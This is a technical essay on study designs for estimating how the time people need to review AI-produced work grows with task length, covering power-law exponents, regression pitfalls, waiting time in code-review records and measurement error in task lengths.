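# Study designs for estimating how review time grows with task length

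## What the exponent measures and the three curves behind it

People usually take longer to check a longer piece of work done by an AI system. How much longer is an open question, and researchers often express the answer as one number, the exponent β in T = k·L^β. Here T is the time the check takes, L is the length of the task, and k is a constant that sets the scale. With β = 1, a task ten times as long takes ten times as long to check. With β = 0.5 it takes about three times as long, and with β = 1.5 about thirty-two times. Researchers can estimate β from records of past reviews, from similar work in software engineering, or from experiments that lengthen tasks on purpose.

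The exponent matters because it determines how many hours of expert attention an organisation needs as it hands AI systems longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. Its latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, leading systems now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. Naam disputes this pace in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that task length grew far more slowly between June and October on OpenAI's own internal research work. Slower growth would delay a shortage of reviewers, but some firms already have one. *AI Writes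 Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that at one company that had ordered its engineers to double their output, the share of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%.

### Review time and task length

Review time is the minutes a person actively spends checking one piece of work to a stated standard of thoroughness. Elapsed time is the clock time from submission to decision, including waiting, so it can grow while review time stays the same. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), a controlled experiment, measured review time by timing each subject from opening a pull request to finishing the review and subtracting breaks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merging, which is elapsed time because it includes the hours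 when nobody was reading.

Task length means the number of hours a skilled person would need to do the task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated it by timing people who knew the field but had no prior context on the task. METR (2026) has had to correct readers who took its figures to measure AI running time rather than human labour.

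Review time is sublinear in task length when β is below 1, linear when β equals 1 and superlinear when β is above 1.

### Three curves

Review time need not follow a power law, and it is more natural to start from what a reviewer does. She opens the files, reads the instructions and recalls what the work was for, which takes about as long for a short task as for a long one. Then she checks the parts one by one. She may also have to check the parts against each other, for instance to see whether the figure in the summary matches the table it came from.

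If only the part-by-part checking takes time, the curve is linear, T = bL. Adding the set-up time a gives the fixed-cost model, T = a + bL. Adding the cross-checking gives the interaction model, T = a + bL + cL². The squared term arises because n parts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 8 parts have 28 pairs and 64 parts have 2,016. Suppose each hour of a task produces one part, and a reviewer needs 20 minutes to set up, 10.5 minutes to read each part and one minute to compare each pair. Her review time in minutes is then 20 + 10.5L + L(L − 1)/2, which simplifies to 20 + 10L + 0.5L².

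These numbers are invented for convenience, and T = 20 + 10L is the running example. The table gives review time in minutes, with the local exponent in brackets.

| Task length | Linear: 10L | Fixed-cost: 20 + 10L | Interaction: 20 + 10L + 0.5L² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 (1.00) | 30 (0.33) | 30.5 (0.36) |
| 8 hours | 80 (1.00) | 100 (0.80) | 132 (1.09) |
| 64 hours | 640 (1.00) | 660 (0.97) | 2,708 (1.75) |

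The local exponent is the percentage rise in review time T for a 1% rise in length L, at a given length. A small increase ΔL raises T by (dT/dL)·ΔL, where dT/dL is the slope of the curve at that length. Dividing the proportional rise in time, (dT/dL)·ΔL/T, by the proportional rise in length, ΔL/L, gives the local exponent, (dT/dL)·(L/T). For a pure power law, it equals the power law's exponent β at every length.

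For the fixed-cost model, dT/dL is b, so the local exponent is bL/(a + bL), the share of review time spent on part-by-part checking. In the example, that share is 10 of 30 minutes for a one-hour task, 80 of 100 for an eight-hour task and 640 of 660 for a 64-hour task. For the interaction model, the local exponent is (bL + 2cL²)/(a + bL + cL²). This is the average of 0, 1 and 2, weighted by the minutes spent on set-up, part-by-part checking and cross-checking respectively. It rises above 1 when cL² exceeds a, at about 6.3 hours in the example.

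So a single exponent holds only for a range of task lengths. A team whose reviews follow the interaction curve, and who measured an exponent of 0.36 on one-hour tasks, would expect a 64-hour task to need about 137 minutes of review, but the curve gives 2,708 minutes. The curve's shape also determines whether review stays worthwhile. On the fixed-cost curve, checking a long task takes about a sixth of the time needed to do it, however long the task gets. On the interaction curve, checking takes as long as doing the work at about 100 hours, and longer than doing it beyond that.

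### What people have assumed about the shape

Published positions cover the whole range, and few of them rest on timed reviews. In *The Humble Programmer*, his 1972 Turing Award lecture, Dijkstra mentioned a supposed law of nature that the effort of designing a program grows with the square of its length. He answered that nobody had proved it and that it need not hold, because a programmer who uses abstraction well can understand a program with effort proportional to its length. Dijkstra's *On Understanding Programs* gives the example of a program made of N successive if-then-else choices. Understanding it takes 3N steps of reasoning if the reader first establishes what each choice accomplishes as a unit, but N·2^N if the reader traces every route through the program. For ten choices, that is 30 steps against 10,240. The program's length is the same with either method, so any study of β partly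 measures how the reviewers work.

Liang (2026) defends the linear curve in *The Novelty Bottleneck*. The paper models the human effort of working with AI agents as the sum of specifying, verifying, correcting and dividing up the work. Simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions gave fitted exponents between 0.999 and 1.004. These exponents are not evidence about reviewers, because the model assumes constant effort per decision. Liang states that linearity is an assumption and that it fails for verification where tests or proofs let a machine do the checking. Other work assumes a linear curve without arguing for it, such as the experiments in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026), which take review effort directly from the length of the deliverable.

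Anecdotal claims from programmers point the other way. The contributor's guide for Chromium, the open-source browser project, warns that "review time often increases exponentially with patch size", which *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes and classes as anecdotal. The most optimistic claims come from the theory of debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judge decides. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves theorems in which a constant amount of human judgement is enough however long the computation is, and in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) the number of judge queries grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Both results correspond to an exponent at or near zero. However, they limit the number of judgements rather than the time spent on them, and a judgement about a longer piece of work may take longer.

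### Reading an exponent off data

A single average cannot show which curve is right. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, reports that experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work that would take 404 minutes to produce. All three curves come within two minutes of that point: a linear curve at 16 minutes per hour of task, a fixed-cost curve with 20 minutes of set-up and 13 minutes per hour, and the invented interaction curve above. To tell them apart, a study needs reviews at several task lengths and a way to summarise the trend.

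The usual method is a regression, which finds the line closest to a set of points. The line's slope is how much the vertical quantity rises, on average, for each one-unit increase in the horizontal quantity. For reviews that fell exactly on T = 20 + 10L, the slope would be 10 minutes per hour. A correlation instead measures how closely the points follow the line. *DeputyDev* (2025) found correlations of only 0.095, 0.004 and 0.052 between the lines of code in a change and the time to review it, in three groups of pull requests. Size therefore predicted review time very poorly in those groups, but the correlations alone don't give an exponent.

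To estimate the exponent, the analyst puts review time and task length on logarithmic scales, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so 1, 8 and 64 hours are evenly spaced. Taking logarithms turns T = k·L^β into log T = log k + β·log L, a straight line with slope β. Fitting that line is called a log-log regression. The fixed-cost and interaction curves are still bent on this scale, but the regression gives each a single slope, which is 0.74 for the fixed-cost curve and 1.08 for the interaction curve when fitted to the three lengths in the table. The interaction curve's local exponent climbs from 0.36 to 1.75, but someone who saw only the 1.08 would conclude that review time is roughly linear in task length. Whether a study can detect the bend depends on which task lengths it includes.

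A regression on logarithms also describes the typical review rather than the average one. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that, in studies of time saved, such a regression estimates a ratio of geometric means, which can show a saving where the ratio of ordinary means shows a loss, or the reverse. Staffing depends on total hours, and therefore on the ordinary mean. The exponents for the two means agree if review times vary by the same proportion at every task length. If they vary more for long tasks, total hours grow faster with task length than the fitted exponent suggests. For example, if review times are lognormal (normally distributed on the logarithmic scale) and their standard deviation in natural logarithms rises from 0.5 at one hour to 1.0 at eight, the exponent for total hours is about 0.18 higher than the fitted one.

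A confound is something that changes along with task length and separately affects review time. Suppose all the eight-hour tasks in a sample happen to use a programming language the reviewers barely know, which makes every check take 50% longer. The eight-hour reviews then take 150 minutes instead of 100, and the slope between one and eight hours comes out at 0.77 instead of 0.58. The extra 0.19 is due to the unfamiliar language rather than task length.

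### The quantity to estimate

A study should therefore estimate how active review time changes when only length changes and thoroughness stays fixed. Both conditions are hard to meet. Changing only length means that the same reviewer does more of the same kind of work at the same difficulty. Thoroughness has to stay fixed because a reviewer can always save time by looking less closely, which Lijo likens to borrowing against the errors that slip through.

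The estimate also depends on how the study measures length, which could be by human working time, by the size of the output in words or lines of code, or by the number of steps the AI system took. If a task that takes twice as long yields only 1.5 times as many lines, and review time is proportional to lines, then β is 1 in lines and 0.58 in hours, and both figures are correct. In practice, there is seldom such a simple conversion between lines and hours. *The standard coder* (2019) found the correlation between lines changed and time spent coding to be "neither strong nor linear", with deleted lines taking almost no effort, so a change that deletes 500 lines can be long in lines but short in working time.

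Even human working time depends on who does the task. On a set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A constant ratio would change k but not β. But suppose, for illustration, that the ratio were 5 for tasks that take a maintainer one hour and 18 for tasks that take eight. If review time were proportional to maintainers' hours, it would then have an exponent of 0.62 in contractors' hours.

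When task length is measured in steps, the available data may cover only a narrow range. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. An exponent estimated from records of such systems would describe reviews of one to ten steps, and the curves above are a reason not to extrapolate it to a run of several hundred.

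## Regressions on existing review records

Companies and open-source projects keep records of millions of finished reviews, including the size of each change and the time of each step. Running a log-log regression on these records is the easiest way to estimate β because it requires no experiment. But the regression describes the typical review, while a staffing plan needs the total review time. The recorded times also consist mostly of waiting time.

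### Fitting and reading the line

The regression fits a straight line to the logarithms of task length and review time by minimizing the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. On a logarithmic scale, a vertical distance represents a ratio, so a review that took twice as long as the line predicts counts as much as one that took half as long.

With a slope of 0.6, a task ten times as long takes about four times (10^0.6) as long to check. If a one-hour task took 30 minutes to check, a ten-hour task would take about two hours and a hundred-hour task about eight. The checking time per hour of work would fall from 30 minutes to 12, and then to just under five.

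### Typical time and total time

A log-log regression line follows the geometric mean of review times, so it can greatly underestimate total hours when review times vary more for long tasks than for short ones. Suppose every one-hour task takes 30 minutes to review, while half of the ten-hour tasks take 30 minutes and the other half take 480. The geometric mean for the ten-hour tasks is 120 minutes, four times that for the one-hour tasks, so the log-log slope is 0.60. The ordinary mean is 255 minutes, 8.5 times that for the one-hour tasks, which gives a slope of 0.93. A team reviewing a hundred ten-hour tasks would budget 200 hours from the log-log line but need 425.

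Santos Silva and Tenreyro (2006), in *The Log of Gravity*, showed that this problem distorted estimates of how trade between countries depends on their incomes and the distance between them. They recommended a Poisson-type regression, which fits the curve k·L^β to the minutes instead of their logarithms. It chooses k and β so that the gaps between actual and fitted minutes add up to zero, both as they stand and when each gap is multiplied by the logarithm of the task's length. In the example, the fitted curve passes through 30 and 255 minutes and has an exponent of 0.93. The data need not be counts or follow a Poisson distribution, as long as the curve has the right shape for the mean. However, a few extremely long reviews can move the estimate a lot.

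Such extremes are common in code review. In *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022) collected 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects. The mean time from proposal to merging was 182 hours and the median was 17. A gap this wide could bias the slope substantially if it widens with the size of the change, though the gap alone does not cause bias.

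### What the code review records show

No study published by November 2026 appears to give an exponent for the active time people spend reviewing AI-written work. Several studies relate the size of a code change to elapsed time, and some of their figures convert into a rough exponent.

Kudrjavets and colleagues' figures show a weak relationship between the size of a change and its time to merge, although they summarise the result as no relationship. The Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking of changes by size with their ranking by time and is 0 for no match and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.26 across the 826,259 changes left after cleaning. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.37 across ten programming languages. The day of the week and company ownership of the project made almost no difference. In another 401,790 reviews, from eight projects that use the review tools Gerrit and Phabricator,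 the correlation with time to merge was between 0.13 and 0.30.

In the GitHub data, the correlation is close to the slope of a log-log line, which equals the correlation between the logarithms multiplied by the ratio of their spreads. The two spreads are nearly equal, since the 90th percentile is about 17 times the median for size and about 18 times for time. If both quantities are roughly lognormal, the exponent is therefore about 0.27, and a change with ten times as many lines would take about 1.9 times as long to merge. That effect is small, though not zero, for a developer deciding whether to split up a change, which was the decision the study examined.

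Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, fitted a Cox model to 643,272 pull requests from projects written mainly in Python. The model estimates the merge rate, which is how likely a pull request is to merge at each moment if it hasn't merged yet. It can therefore include pull requests that never merged, which a regression on merge times has to drop, and it compares pull requests only within the same project. Among those that GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, had not reviewed, each 2.7-fold increase in lines added (one unit on the natural log scale) went with a 9.6% lower merge rate, so ten times as many added lines corresponds to a merge rate about 21% lower.

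If the merge rate stayed constant while a change was open, a 21% lower rate would mean a wait about 26% longer, which gives an exponent of about 0.10. In practice, many changes merge quickly and the rest stay open much longer. If the merge rate were inversely proportional to the square root of the time a change had been open, the exponent would be about 0.20. The merge rate declined slightly more steeply with size for changes that Copilot had reviewed. Some of the decline may reflect rejections, because the model treats rejected changes as not yet merged.

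As in many such studies, Xu and colleagues added one to the number of lines before taking logarithms, because zero has no logarithm. This matters little for large changes but distorts small ones. An increase from one line to ten is treated as an increase from 2 to 11, so a true exponent of 0.6 would be estimated as 0.81 over that range. In the GitHub data of Kudrjavets and colleagues, more than 11% of changes affected a single line.

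*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* comes closest to the regression needed here. It covers 196,212 pull requests at one company, and one of its equations relates the logarithm of review time to the logarithms of lines and files changed, adjusting for the author, the month and whether the company had labelled the change as AI-written. The paper reports the effect of the AI label but not the coefficients for size. Even if it did, the coefficient for lines would differ from β, because it holds the number of files fixed, and longer tasks usually touch more files. If the coefficients were 0.3 for lines and 0.2 for files, and the number of files grew with the square root of the number of lines, the exponent in lines would be 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4.

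The study's other results allow a cruder estimate. After developers at the company adopted AI tools, their average pull request grew by about 37% and its average review time by about 12%. Dividing the logarithm of the growth factor for review time by the logarithm of the growth factor for size gives an exponent of 0.35. This calculation assumes that AI tools lengthened reviews only by making changes bigger, which is false because AI-labelled changes also took longer to review than other changes of the same size.

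### Elapsed time and active time

All of these estimates use elapsed time, and very little of that is reading. In the GitHub data, the median size was 22 lines and the median change merged after 17 hours. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes to read 22 lines, reading makes up about 1.5% of the elapsed time. If waiting does not depend on size, the local exponent of elapsed time is the local exponent of reading time multiplied by reading's share of the total. Even if reading time were exactly proportional to size, it would contribute only about 0.015 to the elapsed exponent. Nearly all of the 0.27 must therefore come from something else, such as longer queues for large changes, more rounds of revision or slower automated tests.

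The running example shows how waiting time can bias estimates in either direction. Active review time is again 20 + 10L minutes. One column adds a constant wait of 16 hours. The other adds a wait of two hours for each hour of task length, as might happen if reviewers put off long reviews.

| Task length | Active review time | Elapsed time, constant wait | Elapsed time, wait grows with length |
|---|---|---|---|
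| 1 hour | 30 min | 990 min | 150 min |
| 8 hours | 100 min | 1,060 min | 1,060 min |
| 64 hours | 660 min | 1,620 min | 8,340 min |
| Log-log slope | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.97 |

The reviewers do the same work in all three columns. An analyst with only elapsed times could report that review time hardly grows with task length, or that it grows almost in proportion, depending on how the team manages its queue. Collecting more records would not fix this error, because elapsed time includes time spent waiting in the queue.

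Dividing elapsed time into phases removes some of the waiting. For Gerrit and Phabricator, Kudrjavets and colleagues could measure the time until a reviewer accepted a change separately from the time until it merged. Both had almost the same correlation with size, so delays after approval do not explain why the relationship is weak. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* separates the wait for a first human review from the time between that review and merging. The 20% delay for AI-labelled changes arose in the second phase, and the first phase was also about 15% longer at equal size.

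However, the boundary between the phases does not reliably separate waiting from reading. The second phase begins with the first comment or review by someone other than the author. When a reviewer reads a change and approves it without comment, the approval itself starts the second phase, so all of her reading counts as waiting. About half of the company's pull requests received only silent approvals.

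Elapsed time can also shift because a company changes its process. At the same company, the slowest tenth of changes took at least 66 hours from first commit to merging at the worst point in 2025. The delay then shrank because the company let more changes skip human review, not because reviewers became faster. Among changes that still received written human comments, the slowest tenth still took about 73 hours or more in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge in AI-written code.

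### Counting comments instead of minutes

Some researchers count interactions instead of measuring elapsed time, which includes waiting. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied 33,707 pull requests written by AI agents. They defined effort as the number of reviews and comments on a pull request, and found a correlation of about 0.6 between effort and size. They contrast this with the weak correlations that earlier work found between size and time to merge, and conclude that the two measures capture different things. This fits the argument that waiting hides a relationship between the size of a change and the work of reviewing it.

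Comment counts are also an imperfect measure of review time, because a reviewer can spend an hour on a change and leave one comment, or leave ten comments about spelling in five minutes. If long changes get fewer comments per minute of reading, because the reviewer tires or writes one general objection, the exponent for comments will be lower than the exponent for minutes.

A slope fitted to many projects at once may also partly reflect differences between projects, such as which ones have large changes. Dao and colleagues tested how well size alone could identify the most demanding fifth of changes. Their score is the probability that the model ranks a demanding change above an ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. Size alone scored 0.93 on later changes but only 0.65 on projects that were not in the training data.

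Changes merged without proper review can also bias a log-log regression on the same data. Of all the changes, 28.3% merged within a minute, too fast for anyone to have reviewed them properly. Their median size was 68 changed lines, against 104 for the rest. The share merged within a minute ranged from 43% for OpenAI's Codex to 0.1% for GitHub Copilot. If 30% of one-hour tasks and 10% of eight-hour tasks merge after one minute, and the remaining reviews take 30 and 100 minutes respectively, the log-log slope between the two lengths is 0.85, against 0.58 for the real reviews alone. The one-minute merges affect the slope this much because, on a log scale, one minute is as far below 30 minutes as 900 minutes is above it.

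Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, tried to predict the number of comments on a pull request and its time to merge from what a maintainer can see when it is opened, including its size, description and project. Their models explained 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge, with an average error of 24 hours in time to merge. They attribute the unexplained variation to reviewers' availability, queues and the habits of each project. The slope of review time against task length could be 1 even with only 12% of the variation explained, if other influences scatter the times widely enough. The models don't estimate this slope, because they combine many decision trees instead of fitting one line.

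In review records of any kind, lines of code are a noisy measure of task length, which flattens the estimated slope. Larger changes may also be harder per line, which would confound length with difficulty.

### A survey and a set of timed reviews

Surveys can show what reviewers do with their time, which review records do not. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes. For AI-written changes, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving. While still uncertain, 43.9% would block approval of an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Respondents also gave higher priority to inspecting the tests, checking the surrounding context and running the code themselves when the change was AI-written.

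Answers like these help an analyst decide which terms a model of review time needs. Getting the code to run on one's own machine probably takes about the same time whatever the length of the change, while the time needed to check a change against its context may grow faster than its length. The answers are also a reason not to pool human-written and AI-written changes in one regression. Reviewers appear to apply a stricter standard to AI-written changes, so the estimated slope would be biased if the share of those changes varied with length. But a ranking of activities can't provide a slope, because it includes neither minutes nor task lengths. What people report may also differ from what they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment with 385 developers that found no clear effect of an AI label on whether they accepted a code revision.

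Patwardhan and colleagues' benchmark of professional tasks has the best published timing of experts checking AI work. Monitoring software recorded how long each expert took to grade a task for the first time, and the average was 109 minutes. These times are much closer to active time than anything in the code review records. However, the experts were ranking two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which may take more or less time than deciding whether one piece is safe to use.

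A single average gives a ratio but not a slope. Even the ratio is uncertain, because the paper gives two averages for the time needed to do its 220 tasks. Checking took 27% as long as doing the work if the average is 404 minutes, but 19% if it is the 9.49 hours in the paper's summary of task characteristics.

The tasks ranged from half an hour to 100 hours, and this spread affects which curves the average can rule out. The invented interaction curve, 20 + 10L + 0.5L², matches the average of 109 minutes only if every task takes 404 minutes. Averaged over tasks as spread out as those in the summary, it would give about 250 minutes, because the few longest tasks add so much. The data therefore count against that curve, but they don't rule out curves that rise more slowly. T = 11.5L, T = 20 + 9.4L and T = 20 + 5L + 0.15L² fit the average equally well, yet for a 64-hour task they predict about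 740, 620 and 950 minutes.

Review times for individual tasks would help a lot in distinguishing these curves, because the longest task is 200 times as long as the shortest. OpenAI, which built the benchmark, presumably has these times, since the paper's cost formulas include a review time for each task.

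## Noisy lengths and filtered data: the lesson of software cost estimates

Software engineers have spent decades estimating a similar exponent by fitting Effort = a·Size^b to records of finished projects. Effort is the hours a project took, and size is the amount of software it produced, measured in lines of code or in function points (a count of what the software does for its users). If b is below 1, large projects need less work per unit of size than small ones, so merging small projects might save effort. If b is above 1, splitting large projects would save effort.

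Comstock, Jiang and Davies (2011), in *Economies and Diseconomies of Scale in Software Development*, reported no consensus on whether productivity rises with project size (b below 1) or falls (b above 1). A 2001 survey of twelve studies found values of b from 0.66 to 1.49, eight of them below 1. Most practitioners seemed to believe that b was above 1, because large projects need proportionally more management and testing. Jørgensen and Kitchenham (2012), in *Interpretation Problems Related to the Use of Regression Models*, attributed much of this disagreement to the regressions. Their argument also applies to review time, because T = k·L^β has the same form and analysts fit it to the same kind of records.

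### Two regressions on the same data

A log-log regression of effort on size gives a slope b1. An analyst can also regress size on effort, which gives a slope b2. If every project lay exactly on one line, b2 would equal 1/b1, and the two regressions would agree about b. Real projects scatter around the line. As with the GitHub data, each slope is the correlation r multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. With s_E and s_S for the standard deviations of log effort and log size,

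b1 = r·s_E/s_S and b2 = r·s_S/s_E, so b1·b2 = r².

The second regression, of size on effort, therefore implies an exponent of 1/b2. This equals b1/r², so it is larger than b1 whenever the correlation is imperfect. For example, if the two spreads are equal and r is 0.8, a common value in software data, both slopes are 0.8. Regressing effort on size then gives an exponent of 0.8, while regressing size on effort gives 1.25.

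Jørgensen and Kitchenham ran both regressions on ten data sets they had at hand, without checking the quality of each. The two regressions gave consistent results in only two data sets, probably because those had too few projects to distinguish any exponent from 1. In one data set, regressing effort on size gave an exponent significantly below 1, while regressing size on effort gave one significantly above 1. In the other seven, only one regression gave an exponent significantly different from 1. Regressing effort on size never gave an exponent significantly above 1, and regressing size on effort never gave one significantly below 1. In another example, from a telecom company, the reversed regression implied an exponent of 1.47, while the paper prints the ordinary slope as 0.52 in one place and 0.68 in another.

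The results conflict because each regression attributes all the scatter to one variable. *Uncertainty in data causes inconsistent models to be fitted*, a post on the software statistics blog Shape of Code, shows this with two plots of the same projects. Regressing effort on size minimises the vertical distances to the line, as if the sizes were exact, while the reversed regression minimises the horizontal distances, as if the efforts were exact. If both variables contain independent random error and nothing else is wrong, the true exponent lies between the two results.

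For review time, that range can be too wide to be useful. In the 826,259 GitHub changes from the previous section, the correlation between size and time to merge was about 0.26, and the estimated exponent was about 0.27. The reversed regression gives an exponent of 0.27 / 0.26², or about 4.0, so the range runs from about 0.27 to 4.0.

Review times differ between reviewers and between kinds of work even when task length is the same. This variation does not bias a regression of time on length, but it inflates the exponent from the reversed regression, of length on time. A disagreement between the two is therefore not enough to discredit the regression of time on length. Its reliability depends on how much error the length measure contains.

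### Random error in the size measure

Jørgensen and Kitchenham simulated 3,000 projects with sizes spread evenly between 100 and 200 units and effort exactly equal to size, so the true exponent was 1. They then multiplied each size and each effort by a random factor that averaged 1 and had a standard deviation of 0.1. Regressing effort on size estimated the exponent at 0.80. When they added errors only to effort, the estimate was 1.

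Errors in size flatten the slope because they move points sideways without moving them up or down. In terms of the calculation, a regression slope is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the horizontal one. Random error in log size leaves the covariance alone, because the error is unrelated to effort, but it adds to the variance. If V is the variance of the true log sizes and σ² the variance of the errors,

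fitted exponent = true exponent × V/(V + σ²).

This flattening is called attenuation. In the simulation, V is about 0.039 and σ² about 0.010, which gives 0.79.

Errors of 10% are realistic. In one experiment, pairs of people who counted function points for the same software differed by a median of 12%. Jørgensen and Kitchenham reanalysed another set of repeated counts and found a typical spread of 28%. They found no study of errors in recorded effort, but expected these errors to be substantial because developers log their hours inconsistently.

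However, the simulated sizes spanned only a factor of two, less than in most real data sets. If they had spanned a factor of ten, errors of 10% would have reduced the exponent only to 0.98, and errors of 28% to 0.88. Random error in size can therefore make a slightly superlinear relationship look linear, but errors of this magnitude cannot explain an exponent like 0.66 in a data set with a wide range of sizes. The paper's empirical check is also hard to interpret. The paper cites a rank correlation of −0.51 between a data set's spread of sizes and its exponent as evidence that a narrow spread lowers the exponent, but that effect would produce a positive correlation unless the two quantities were ranked in opposite directions.

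### How much error there is in AI task lengths

Task lengths in hours contain far larger errors than function points. Suppose the measured length is typically off by a factor of 1.5, so the error in its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of ln 1.5 = 0.405 and a variance of 0.164. If tasks are spread evenly on the logarithmic scale, the variance of log length is V = (ln r)²/12, where r is the ratio of the longest length to the shortest. For tasks from 15 minutes to 16 hours, r = 64 and V = 1.441, so a true exponent of 1 appears as 1.441/(1.441 + 0.164) = 0.90. For tasks from one to four hours, r = 4 and V = 0.160, so the same true exponent appears as 0.160/(0.160 + 0.164) = 0.49.

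The table gives the exponent a regression would find if review time were exactly proportional to task length.

| Typical error in length | Tasks of 1 to 4 hours | Tasks of 1 to 16 hours | Tasks of 15 minutes to 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Factor of 2 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Factor of 3 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

A superlinear relationship can look sublinear for the same reason. With errors of a factor of 1.5 in task length and tasks of one to four hours, a true exponent of 1.5 appears as 0.74. Widening the range of lengths reduces the problem and helps to detect curvature.

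Analysts cannot avoid attenuation by studying review minutes per hour of task instead. The logarithm of that ratio is log T − log L, so its slope against log L is the fitted exponent minus 1, and any flattening appears as a fall in review time per hour of task. Research on cost overruns has a similar problem. Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham, in *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error*, found that studies that measured project size by actual cost reported larger percentage overruns on larger projects, while studies that used estimated cost reported smaller overruns or no change. They argue that the pattern is partly a statistical artifact, because a project that happens to run over budget also looks larger when its size is measured by actual cost.

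The size of the errors in AI task lengths is uncertain because few people have timed the long tasks. Kwa and colleagues had human times for 148 of their 169 tasks and used researchers' estimates for the other 21. METR's January 2026 update of its task suite included measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Systematic errors in measured task length can bias the exponent upward. Kwa and colleagues averaged only the successful human attempts at each task. People who would have needed longest often failed or gave up, and on the longer tasks often fewer than half the attempts succeeded, so they warn that their ratings of long tasks are probably too low. If review time is proportional to length, and a study rates a 16-hour task at eight hours but a one-hour task correctly, review time grows 16-fold while measured length grows eightfold, and the fitted exponent is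 1.33 instead of 1. The researchers also watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Counting this time as task length overstates the work in the shortest tasks, which also compresses the range of measured lengths.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of task lengths, estimated by workers themselves. People with experience in an occupation judged AI answers to more than 12,000 text-based tasks from that occupation and reported how long each task would take a person. The middle 80% of these lengths ran from half an hour to 25 hours. The study measured how often AI answers were acceptable rather than how long people took to check them, but the question of error in task length is the same.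 The log-odds of success fell by only 0.27 for each tenfold increase in length, compared with 1.08 in the data of Kwa and colleagues.

Random error in the workers' estimates could have produced some of this difference. Mertens and colleagues tested this by starting from a true slope of −1.08 and adding increasingly large random errors to the recorded lengths. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5. They consider an error that large implausible but accept that some attenuation may remain.

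That simulation appears to treat the recorded lengths as exact and then add errors to them. If the recorded lengths already contain error, the true lengths vary less than the recorded ones. Error would then have to make up three quarters of the recorded variance to shrink the slope to a quarter. Given the spread of the recorded lengths, this corresponds to a median error of a factor of about 2.4. That would still be large for people describing familiar work, but when nobody timed the tasks, it is much less implausible than a factor of 5.5.

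Mertens and colleagues also checked whether it mattered when workers estimated task length. The slope was −0.262 for lengths rated before the workers judged the AI answers and −0.270 for lengths rated afterwards, so the timing made almost no difference. This is useful for a study of review time, in which a reviewer who has just struggled with a piece of work might overrate its length and so make the exponent too steep. But it does not show how accurate the ratings are, because equally large errors in both sets of ratings would flatten the two slopes equally. Comparing different workers' independent ratings of the same task would show their accuracy.

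### Correcting for error in length

The most direct remedy is to measure each length several times. Averaging the logarithms of four independent measurements divides the error variance by four. With errors of a factor of 1.5 and tasks of one to four hours, this raises the estimated exponent from 0.49 to 0.80, as much as extending the range to 16 hours would.

Repeated measurements can also remove the bias without averaging. Suppose two people time themselves on every task, and their errors are independent. The covariance of log review time with the second person's log length is βV, and the covariance between the two people's log lengths is V, because independent errors contribute nothing to either. Dividing the first covariance by the second gives β. Statisticians call the second person's measurement an instrumental variable. The method fails if both people make the same mistakes, for instance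 because both lack context that a regular team member would have.

With only one measurement per task, the analyst has to assume how large the measurement error is in order to correct for it. The analyst can then multiply the fitted exponent by (V + σ²)/V, where V is the variance of the true log lengths, σ² is the variance of the error, and V + σ² is the variance of the measured log lengths. Jørgensen and Kitchenham write this factor as 1 plus the ratio of the error variance to the variance of log size, which they describe as the total variance. Their formula is exact only with the variance of the true log sizes. With the measured variance, their simulated exponent of 0.80 would rise to 0.96 instead of 1.

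The corrected exponent is very sensitive to the assumed error when the range of lengths is narrow. For tasks of one to four hours, the uncorrected exponent is 0.49, while the true exponent is 1 and the true error is a factor of 1.5. Assuming a factor of 1.4 gives a corrected exponent of 0.76, and assuming 1.6 gives 1.55. For tasks of 15 minutes to 16 hours, the same assumptions give 0.97 and 1.04.

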